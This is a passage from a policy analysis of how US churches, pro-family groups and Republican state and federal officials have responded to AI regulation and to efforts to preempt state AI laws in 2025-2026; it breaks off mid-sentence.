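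The most important evangelical text for the prediction is *Christianity in the Age of AI*, an open letter to Trump dated 21 May 2025. Its lead signers were Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, who had advised Trump's first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez, who heads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration. Fox News counted 18 signers when the letter was released. The list has since grown and includes Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

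The letter asks Trump to have an advisory council with religious members consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. It also asks that the country build AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Few religious texts on AI come closer to the argument about catastrophic risk. But the signers also tell Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence" and that America must win the AI race because "there is no alternative".

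Those two demands could conflict. If a company told Trump that it could beat China only by building a machine it did not fully control, he could not tell from the letter which demand should come first. The letter also proposes no law. Perrigo noted that it still departed from the White House's position, since many of Trump's AI advisers dismissed the idea that a system might escape control. He also reported that the Future of Life Institute, which later organized the call to prohibit superintelligence, had sent the letter to journalists. The institute also hosts the letter. Safety campaigners therefore helped to promote it, much as they later helped to start Humans First, though nothing suggests that the pastors were insincere.

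In *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*, the National Association of Evangelicals, an umbrella group for many denominations, opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws while the measure was still in Trump's budget bill. It argued that both federal and state governments have a part in protecting people from AI.

The Catholic Church has said more about AI than any Protestant body. Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, chose his name partly because Leo XIII had led the Church during the Industrial Revolution. On 15 May 2026 he signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. Giraud, in *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism*, reads it as neither hostile to modern life nor confident that technology will solve its problems. In *Archbishop Coakley Welcomes Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical,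 Magnifica Humanitas*, Archbishop Paul Coakley, president of the US bishops' conference, welcomed it as a reminder that "no technology can replace a child of God".

The American bishops had already written to Congress on 9 June 2025. Their *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), signed by the chairmen of several committees, asked for "a regulatory framework informed by ethical principles". It also insisted on human control over every weapon system, according to Angelus News. After the encyclical, the bishops' conference published a list of ten steps that includes protecting children, promoting the dignity of work and keeping human beings responsible for decisions. In December 2026 several bishops endorsed an open letter against moves in Delaware and Argentina to recognize companies run by AI agents, as reported in *Several US bishops protest legal 'personhood'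 for AI* (Christian, 2026). The open letter applies the dignity argument to corporate law, and that argument does not depend on whether the agents are dangerous.

The Catholic hierarchy is not part of the Republican coalition. The bishops addressed their letter to the leaders of both parties. They oppose most Democrats on abortion and often oppose Trump on immigration, and their ten steps include "international cooperation rooted in solidarity", which fits badly with a race for global dominance. Their statements therefore aren't evidence against a forecast about Republican officials, but they may matter indirectly by giving Catholic Republicans such as JD Vance an authority other than Trump on what AI is for.

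### The pro-family lobby

Among the groups that turn churches' principles into bills, the most active on AI is the Institute for Family Studies, a Virginia think tank that mainly studies marriage and children. Michael Toscano, who directs its technology work, wants the White House to set up an interagency working group on technology and the family. He also wants an AI council that would bring the president's science adviser together with religious Americans. He proposed this in January 2026, eight months after the pastors had asked Trump for something similar, which suggests their letter had produced little.

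The institute has mainly demanded that Washington not override state AI laws before it has a strong federal standard to replace them. On 5 December 2025, it and 21 other organizations asked Trump not to sign an order against those laws, in *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). They cited the institute's own poll, which found three-to-one opposition to preemption, but argued mainly from the deaths of children. The signers included conservative groups such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Common Sense Media and a lobbying arm of the American Psychological Association also signed, as did Encode AI, which campaigns on catastrophic risk as well. Such a broad alliance would be hard to maintain on abortion or gender, and the letter avoids religious claims that might have divided it.

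In March 2026 the institute joined Heritage, the Family Policy Alliance and others in a new coalition called Alliance for Better Future. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that it would spend at least $10 million that year. That minimum is a small fraction of what Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced, but it's a lot for groups that usually rely on op-eds and testimony. Heritage's membership also matters because few organizations are closer to the center of the conservative movement.

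The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a religious conservative think tank in Washington, writes model laws for states to copy. Its proposal for AI companions would require companies to verify users' ages and bar children from the products, according to *The SAFE CHAT Act Summary* (2025). The legal strategy comes from pornography law. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification requirement for pornography sites, using a more lenient test than it applies to most limits on speech. Lawrence, in *Model Legislation*, argues that courts could apply the same test to companion chatbots. Courts may decline to, because a 15-year-old has a right to hear much of what a chatbot says.

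These groups have won some policy fights, usually alongside many others. They opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99–1 in July 2025. They also opposed adding preemption to that year's defense bill, and Republican leaders dropped the attempt. They failed to stop Trump's order, signed on 11 December, but it contained an exception for child safety laws.

Within two months the groups were accusing the White House of ignoring the exception. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, had introduced HB286, a bill to require safety plans from AI developers. The White House told Utah lawmakers that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable" (*Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law*, Deseret News, 2026). *The White House is wrong. Utah voters want safe AI*, an opinion piece on the institute's website,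 said the administration had "abruptly reneged". Two narrower Utah bills, on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships, kept advancing, according to Cabrera's (2026) *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*.

By June the administration was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age checks if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). The offer could reasonably tempt a family group, since the Kids Online Safety Act and age checks are close to what it has wanted for years. It would be a bad deal for a person worried about catastrophic risk, because states would lose the power to regulate dangerous models and the federal laws would do nothing about those models.

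### The religious case for AI

Many of the same texts welcome AI. The Southern Baptist resolution credits technology to abilities God gave people, and mentions "unprecedented opportunities for advancement". Johnnie Moore and Rodriguez go further and want the AI revolution to accelerate, provided that it does so responsibly. On this view, refusing a tool that could cure diseases would be a failure to love one's neighbor. Moore and Rodriguez also write that Christians founded the first hospitals and universities in many countries and now use the latest technology to reach millions of people online.

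In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (Camosy, 2026), published by the conservative Washington Examiner, Catholic ethicist Charles Camosy accepts that transhumanism has adherents in Silicon Valley but holds that many people at the AI labs share the Church's vision of humanity. If he is right, the second premise of the dignity argument applies to fewer projects than Hawley and Bannon suppose.

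Peter Thiel, the investor who helped fund Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, makes the most openly anti-regulatory Christian argument. In lectures and interviews in 2025, he warned that the Antichrist could come to power by promising to protect people from catastrophes such as runaway AI. His argument is against world government and gives little reason to oppose a testing program at the Energy Department. Thiel also speaks for the tech right more than for any church. Moore and Rodriguez, who lead religious organizations, want America to win the AI race but also want limits on the technology.

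### Doctrine and party cues

Churchgoers can get elite cues from the pulpit as well as from politicians and broadcasters, and some church texts on AI predate the Republican position they now conflict with. This should make a religious commitment harder to change than an ordinary opinion on a topic like export controls. But Southern Baptist churches govern themselves, and Christianity Today (2025) notes that the convention's resolutions don't compel anyone to act. Most white evangelicals are also loyal Republicans, so a pastor who contradicts Trump may fail to persuade the congregation.

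The Southern Baptists provide an example of each outcome. In 2024 the Republican platform dropped its definition of marriage as the union of one man and one woman. The following June, the messengers at the Southern Baptists' annual meeting still called for an end to legal same-sex marriage. They resisted their party's shift, but they faced little pressure to follow it, because Republican leaders had mostly stopped talking about the subject and weren't asking anyone to endorse such marriages.

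On immigration, Southern Baptists moved toward the Republican Party. In 2018 their convention supported a path to legal status for immigrants living in the country without authorization. In 2026, as Trump carried out mass deportations, members met to debate a resolution that compassion should not get in the way of deportation, according to *SBC tries to move on from abuse crisis*. They adopted an immigration resolution on 10 June, Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts set of hot-button resolutions, elects officers* (2026) reported. According to Baptist Messenger's summary, they affirmed both border enforcement and the dignity of immigrants. The shift was toward Trump's position, though some messengers may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to him.

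The difference probably comes from how much the doctrine settles. The Baptist confession of faith defines marriage, so a member who yielded on marriage would have to contradict it. Belief in the dignity of immigrants doesn't determine how many people the government should deport, so the convention could keep the belief and change the policy it supported.

AI regulation looks more like immigration. Christian doctrine may well determine whether a machine can be a legal person, and it weighs heavily on whether a child should have an artificial companion. But it offers almost no guidance on which models the Energy Department should test before release. A Southern Baptist could accept Trump's voluntary accord on that question and still affirm all of the 2023 resolution.

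## Republican state officials and the fight over overriding state AI laws

The churches and family groups that opposed the moratorium on state AI laws had more powerful allies in state government. Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators did not want Congress to override their states' AI laws, and in 2025 they helped defeat two attempts to do so, even though their own party controlled Congress. But the argument was mostly about who may regulate AI, whereas the forecasters had worried about whether Republicans would want to regulate it at all.

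### How Washington can override a state

Federal law prevails over conflicting state law under the Constitution, so Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute that contradicts them or reserves the subject for the federal government. The statute can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more of companies than federal law does, or a floor, which lets states add stricter rules but not weaker ones. Congress can also leave state laws in place and offer money to states that agree not to enforce them.

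A president has much less power to override state laws. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. It can direct government lawyers to sue a state, but judges will strike down the state's law only if it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has authorized it to. Since 2025, supporters of preemption have tried nearly all of these methods.

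| Date | Attempt | What it would do to state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Ban enforcement for ten years | Passed the House |
| June 2025 | Senate budget bill | Withhold federal money for ten years from states that regulate | Gave way to a compromise |
| June 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise | The same for five years, with exemptions | Collapsed within a day |
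| Late 2025 | Defense bill | Override most of them | Republican leaders dropped it |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Challenge them in court and withhold money | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Replace them with a light national standard | No statute so far |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new duties for developers in three areas | Sponsor now wants a floor |

### The ban that House Republicans passed

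Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed the moratorium in 2024, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. The following May, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, got it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems for ten years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted exceptions for general laws that don't single out AI and for laws meant to help AI spread. The bill did not replace the state rules with federal ones.

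The House passed the package on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, with no Democratic support. Greene voted for it without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and on paper her vote alone could have stopped it. *A view from DC*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recounts that Guthrie later conceded that "we didn't socialize it" enough among House Republicans. Within two weeks, a group of hardline House conservatives who had voted for the bill asked the Senate to remove the moratorium. They wrote that Congress "does not fully understand the implications" of AI, according to The Hill's *GOP squares off over AI ban*.

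House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which complicates using the later Senate vote as evidence of Republican opinion. But the ban was part of Trump's tax and spending bill, and some who voted for the bill hadn't read the AI provision.

The moratorium's supporters also wanted different things from it. Cruz argued that AI is "quintessentially commerce between the states", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, and that fifty sets of rules would cripple it. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wanted to stop "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China. Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, hoped that a pause on state laws would force Congress to write federal ones, and apparently would have let the pause expire with Trump's term. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who works on AI in the House, wanted to give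 Congress time to decide what to do. Young and Obernolte were not asking for an unregulated industry, so even a legislator who had considered the moratorium carefully could vote for it without opposing all AI rules.

### The Republicans who fought it in the Senate

Republican leaders were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, provided each part directly affects the budget. A ban on state AI laws would not qualify by itself, so on 5 June, MeriTalk reported, Republicans on Cruz's Commerce Committee made it a condition on federal broadband money. States that regulated AI would lose access to a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

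Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording put all $42 billion of the broadband program at risk. That gave rural states a reason to object that had nothing to do with AI. On 27 June the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, allowed the provision only if the condition applied to the $500 million.

There were 53 Republicans in the Senate and 47 Democrats, and the Democrats were against the moratorium. To remove it, its opponents needed 51 votes, because Vance, as vice president, could break a tie in its favor. They therefore needed four Republicans. The Texas Tribune (2025) named exactly four as the most ardent opponents:

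- Marsha Blackburn argued that the states had passed protections for children and artists while Congress had not. She appeared with Cantwell on 18 June, along with the Republican attorney general of Tennessee and the Democratic one of Washington state, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025).
- Josh Hawley promised an amendment to remove the provision. "I thought we were the party of individual rights," he told NOTUS, a Washington news site, and he gave people's rights over their data and artists' rights over their work as examples. He also cited the danger to jobs.
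- Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed any federal standard for the time being. "Let the states experiment," he said.
- Rand Paul of Kentucky had come out against the moratorium by 12 June, Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) reported. He later said that he would support an amendment to strip it.

Only Hawley and Blackburn had shown much interest in restraining AI companies. Johnson's reason would apply equally well to a federal rule about milk.

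Two more Republicans had doubts but did not commit to a position. John Cornyn worried about how the provision would affect a new Texas AI law, but he was reluctant to regulate AI from Washington. Rick Scott of Florida would not say how he would vote, only that he "likes states' rights".

### Blackburn's deal and her reversal

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and let states keep certain laws, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and deceptive practices. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). Blackburn's support left the other three opponents one vote short of blocking the moratorium.

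Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than 24 hours, and several groups can claim credit. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, had urged viewers of Bannon's show to call their senators about what he called an "AI amnesty", and Woolf describes Bannon and others angrily contacting Blackburn's office. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* lists child safety advocates, Republican governors and many House Republicans. IAPP points to a letter from 130 organizations about one clause, under which even a child safety law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn asked Cruz to remove the clause and withdrew from the deal after he refused.

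All this happened in about a day, so nobody can say which pressure moved her. The clause is the most convincing explanation, since it would have undone much of what she had bargained for, and this explanation fits her public statement. In the statement, printed in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she complained that technology companies could still "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" and said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own. If the clause was her reason, Bannon played a smaller part in the collapse than his admirers suppose. But she may have noticed the clause's importance only because so many angry people were calling.

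### What the 99–1 vote shows

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Blackburn and Cantwell had offered the amendment with the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins of Maine, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Cruz voted against his own provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement and had played little part in the dispute, voted to keep it.

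The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, had opposed the moratorium. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs it, said the "overwhelming" vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with legislators in both parties (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*).

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who was on the losing side, called the vote a maneuver by Republican leaders to reunite their members before the vote on the whole budget bill. In comments reproduced in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he wrote that they had meant it to be 100–0 to signal that it was not a real count of support, and that the opponents had won a "really close" fight. Chilson had an obvious interest in making the defeat look small, but Mowshowitz, who called the moratorium insane and was delighted to see it fail, believed him. The Center for American Progress,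 a liberal think tank that would have gained from calling the Senate united, also concluded that the provision failed because of how Cruz had drafted it to fit the budget rules, not because nearly every senator opposed a ban.

The head counts from that night support Chilson. After Blackburn walked away, a reporter still counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, one short of the number needed, and Cruz told him that "the night is young". Davis insisted that there were more than three and that the dam was breaking. Once a fourth was certain, no Republican had anything to gain from voting on the record for an unpopular measure that was going to fail.

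Five of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium had publicly fought it or sponsored the amendment: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins. The other 47 include Cruz, two senators who had hinted at doubts (Cornyn and Scott), and perhaps some who had objected in private. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) also counted only "a handful of Republicans" among the dissenters. This suggests that roughly a tenth of Senate Republicans opposed the moratorium when opposition could still change the result.

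That was enough to defeat it, which counts directly against the party-line prediction. The moratorium initially had the support of House and Senate leaders and the White House. Sacks and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, backed it publicly. But Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) found that Trump had never said anything specific about it in public, and Davis says he texted the president advising him to stay neutral. So the dissenters beat their party's leaders without having to vote against a position Trump had openly taken. Afterwards the White House said he fully supported the Senate's version of the bill.

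### Governors and attorneys general

On 27 June, while Cruz was still defending the ten-year version, 17 Republican governors sent Thune and Johnson a letter asking them to take the moratorium out of the bill. Axios published the letter in *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the effort and had already attacked the provision in the Washington Post. The signers, who included Spencer Cox of Utah, governed states from Alaska to South Carolina and made up a majority of the country's Republican governors.

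Sanders and her colleagues endorsed Trump's bill and his "vision of American AI dominance", and objected only to losing "states' powers to protect our citizens". They also praised what they called smart regulation by the states. When the Senate removed the moratorium, Sanders called the result a win for both Trump's bill and Republican governors, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

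Ron DeSantis of Florida did not sign the letter but became one of the harshest critics of preemption later in the year. When Republican leaders tried again that autumn, he wrote that overriding state laws would be "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to StateScoop. In June 2026 he called preemption "bad policy" and "even worse politics", quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026). DeSantis ran against Trump for the 2024 nomination and has criticized him on other subjects, so defying him over AI was less of a departure for DeSantis than for Sanders.

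Greg Abbott of Texas did not sign either. He had just signed a broad AI law, and the moratorium would probably have forced his state to choose between enforcing it and keeping federal money. A missing signature proves little, but ten Republican governors did not sign.

Forty attorneys general also opposed the moratorium in a joint letter in May 2025. At least 12 of them must have been Republicans, because Democrats held the office in only 22 states, and the District of Columbia and the five territories could have added at most six signatures. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, who appeared with Blackburn and Cantwell, was the most prominent of these Republicans. He told Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that it was "really, genuinely scary" to think of a decade in which nobody "with enforcement authority and the will to use it" could act against AI companies.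 In March 2026 he was still uneasy about how close Trump was to the industry.

Some Republican attorneys general have taken legal action against AI companies. Ken Paxton of Texas has relied on his state's law against deceptive trade practices. In September 2024 his office settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for summarizing patients' records, after accusing it of exaggerating how rarely the software made things up. In August 2025 he opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI, a chatbot company, had misleadingly marketed their chatbots as mental health support. Paxton made confronting the big technology companies part of his 2026 campaign for higher office. Florida's attorney general, whom DeSantis picked, sued OpenAI around the start of June 2026.

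These actions show that Republican officials will use the law against AI companies, but they are less informative about the moratorium. Paxton could have brought his cases even under the House's ban, because they rest on a consumer law that applies to any business and the House had exempted general laws. The attorneys general stood to lose the growing number of laws that their legislatures had written specifically for AI.

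### State legislators

State legislators had the most direct stake, because the moratorium would have halted their own work. By the Senate vote, its opponents included legislators from all fifty states. Republicans from six of those states, including Montana and South Carolina, told reporters that Washington was violating the Tenth Amendment, which leaves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Swift and Whitford (2025), in *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement*, called the group "irate". Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, had joined colleagues from Virginia and Utah in a similar protest in early June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025).

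Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said that if Congress overrode her state's new AI laws protecting children, Texas could do nothing about it for about two years. Its legislature normally meets only every other year and had just gone home after passing them. She told Woolf that she had spent more than twenty years as a teacher and school counselor, and that "we don't beta-test on our kids". She also wanted Texas to remain "a light touch regulation state", and she accepted that Congress should set some limited national rules on security and interstate commerce.

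Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, answered the industry's main complaint, that state AI laws create a patchwork, by saying that plenty of other industries already deal with rules that vary by state or town. This is true, but software crosses state lines more easily than a restaurant does, and a rule in one big state can force a company to change its product everywhere.

### The defense bill and Trump's order

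Republican leaders in Congress tried again in late 2025, this time to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. Trump openly supported the attempt. DeSantis and Sanders opposed it, and more than 200 state legislators sent Congress a letter against it, according to The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative news site. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit". Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) described several Republican lawmakers and governors, along with the Democrats, as fiercely opposed.

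"Good," Hawley wrote on X, adding that the provision should "remain OUT". Quartz pointed out that this ban did not get as far as the first, which had passed the House. Because there was no vote, we can't know how many Republicans would have broken with Trump now that he had taken a side. Scalise also said his party was still looking for other places to put the provision.

On 11 December Trump signed an order requiring the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. Fortune (2026) described its target as laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". The Commerce Department had to list these laws, and states that had them would lose part of their federal broadband money. Cruz had used the same broadband program as leverage in June, so the order revived a penalty that the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove.

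The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, 90 days to explain how its rules against deception might override state laws that make AI systems change their answers, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). It also told two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would replace most state ones. The order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and state purchasing applied only to this proposed law, according to the summary in DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026*. The White House promised that officials would not go after state laws that protected children or consumers, but the religious and family groups soon accused it of breaking that promise in Utah.

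In early 2026, the White House stopped Doug Fiefia's Utah bill on safety plans by telling the Republican legislature that it objected, without a lawsuit or a statute. Such pressure probably works better on Trump's own party. California's Democratic legislature has little to fear from his disapproval and may even welcome it. If so, informal preemption is most likely to affect AI laws in the states that voted for him.

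In Colorado, which has a Democratic governor, the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead challenged the state's 2024 AI law in court. The law was among the strictest in the country. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on companies giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that has fought each of these federal moves, complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had been unhappy with the original law since he signed it.

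### Where preemption stands in December 2026

The White House sent Congress its framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for Congress to override state laws on developers' liability. Developers would get protection from lawsuits, and no new agency would regulate them, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026). Such a law might have threatened suits like Florida's against OpenAI more than the original moratorium did.

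Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, hoped to get a bill to Trump's desk within the year. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* found Republicans disagreeing about almost every part of it: whether platforms should be liable for harming children, how to protect writers and musicians, and what to do about data centers. When a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive, Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant", while Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, said she didn't think it was a "bombshell".

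Obernolte, who had wanted the 2025 moratorium as breathing room, then worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and important members of both parties attacked it.

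On 23 July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among its sponsors. Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing risk, hire independent auditors and report serious safety incidents. In return, states could not add "new substantive obligations" for developers on those three subjects. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people that use AI, and their protections for minors. Obernolte said the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) in Ripon Advance, which covers moderate Republicans.

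On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", which would let states go further than federal law. This is nearly the opposite of what House Republicans had passed 18 months earlier. Someone would still have to decide when a state law is "more protective", and a company challenging one in court would have an incentive to argue that it is merely different.

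The Federal Trade Commission missed its 90-day deadline by nearly four months. On 1 July 2026 it asked for public comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. By the end of November, no court had ruled on the administration's theories and Congress had not enacted a statute overriding state AI laws. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout this period.

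In Utah and Colorado, the administration still got part of what Congress had refused it, which makes the 2025 defeats weaker evidence against the party-line prediction. But it had to do so one state at a time, and most state AI laws remain in force.

### Would they have defended any state law?

A skeptic can reply that none of this is really about AI. Governors defend their own powers, attorneys general sue companies that mislead the public, and state legislators dislike having their laws overridden. Sanders could have sent almost the same letter about food labels, and the one she did send praised Trump's plans for AI dominance.

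This is right about some of them, most plainly Johnson. But Republicans do not defend state power on every subject. In the same month that the House passed the moratorium, Senate Republicans voted to revoke California's permission to set stricter car emission rules than federal ones, because they objected to what California was doing with its power. Republicans who fought to keep state AI laws must have objected less to those laws than to California's emission rules, or had more against the companies being regulated. Thierer, who came up with the moratorium, told AP after it failed that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference.

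Some of the objections were also specific to AI. Angela Paxton wrote that Congress should be careful about silencing the states on a technology "as powerful and potentially dangerous as AI". Greene and the House conservatives argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. That is a sensible reason to avoid a ten-year ban, but it would not apply to food labels.

Seventeen Republican governors and at least a dozen Republican attorneys general opposed the largest deregulatory measure on AI that Congress has considered. Many came from states that had passed AI rules. Not all of them wanted to regulate AI, since a person can oppose a ban on rules without wanting any rules, but they still departed from the uniform support for deregulation that forecasters expected of Republicans.

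The skeptic has a better case on catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz wrote that the opposition that defeated the moratorium had "essentially nothing to do" with the dangers he worried about most. Hardly anyone mentioned those dangers aloud, though he suspected they had some influence in the background. The officials talked about children, artists, privacy and states' rights. A year later, two of the Republicans who did mention catastrophic risk, Obernolte and Franklin, were sponsoring a bill to preempt some state laws. Fiefia, by contrast, had wanted Utah itself to require developers to plan for safety. A Republican's position on preemption therefore doesn't reliably show whether that person takes catastrophic risk seriously.

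## Whether Republican critics fear catastrophe or Big Tech

If a Republican's position on preemption doesn't show whether that person fears a catastrophe, the same may be true of most of what the party's critics of AI have said and done. Hawley investigated Meta because its chatbots flirted with children, Paxton relied on a consumer law, and Bannon talks more about billionaires than about machines. Anyone who still believes the forecast can answer that the populist right has disliked technology companies for years and that AI is just another reason. On this view, hostility to Big Tech cannot refute a forecast about catastrophic risk, just as a driver's anger at oil companies over gasoline prices doesn't show that the driver worries about climate change.

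The objection is right about beliefs, since a senator who wants to punish Meta may or may not think AI could escape human control. It is weaker about laws, because a vote for mandatory testing counts the same whatever the motive. A senator who wants to regulate AI companies contradicts the prediction that Republicans will uniformly favor deregulation, even if he has never thought about superintelligence. How much support safety advocates can expect from him depends on how often fear of catastrophe and hostility to Big Tech lead to the same law.

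### Laws that serve both motives

Critics who fear a loss of control and critics who resent the companies can agree most easily on liability. The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill that appeared in early December 2026, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The first group would support the bill because it gives developers a reason to check what a model might do by itself. The second would support it because it would make the companies pay the people they harm. The two groups might still disagree about the size of the damages.

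Mandatory testing also appeals both to critics who fear catastrophe and to those who fear Big Tech. On 16 September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate's leaders for it in a letter posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which lobbies for AI rules. The signers wrote that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They also said that the companies had broken the public's trust and had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They concluded that the government must set safety standards and independent auditors must examine the models. The Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety signed, as did the Institute for Family Studies, whose AI campaign had until then been mostly about children.

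The case for binding rules on catastrophic risk depends on both the danger of AI and distrust of Big Tech. There is little point in auditing every advanced model if the danger is small, and trustworthy companies could do the testing themselves. A Republican who fears catastrophe but does not distrust the companies may well settle for voluntary rules.

### Where the motives conflict

The two fears conflict most clearly over open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. For someone who fears catastrophe, this is the worst kind of release, because the developer can't take the model back or stop users from removing its safeguards. Someone who fears the power of a few companies has good reason to welcome it, because it lets everyone else use AI without depending on those companies.

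Hawley's testing bill fits a fear of catastrophe better than a fear of Big Tech, because it covers open models and makes no exception for small companies. A bill aimed only at Big Tech would probably have exempted both.

Competition raises a similar problem. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in mid-September Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a congressional caucus for small AI businesses. They want to start work on a federal framework for regulating AI and give small companies a part in writing it. That is a sensible response to the dominance of a few companies, but it may do little to prevent a loss of control over AI, which gets harder to prevent as more developers build powerful models.

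The motives also conflict when a company asks for rules. Someone who fears catastrophe may treat a warning from the head of an AI company as evidence, because the executive has seen the systems and has a commercial reason to keep quiet, but someone who distrusts the company will wonder what it stands to gain. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would campaign for strong AI guardrails, the outgoing Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians through PACs. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Massie's dislike of the companies leads him to expect little from the laws that safety advocates want Congress to pass, and he put his hopes in a future president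 and cabinet instead.

Some hostility to Big Tech involves hardly any policy. NOTUS quoted advice that Republican candidates should hold off on preemption to show voters, especially young ones, that they "do not side with Big Tech". A candidate could follow that advice without supporting any rules for AI developers.

### Three camps on the right

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides conservatives into three camps:

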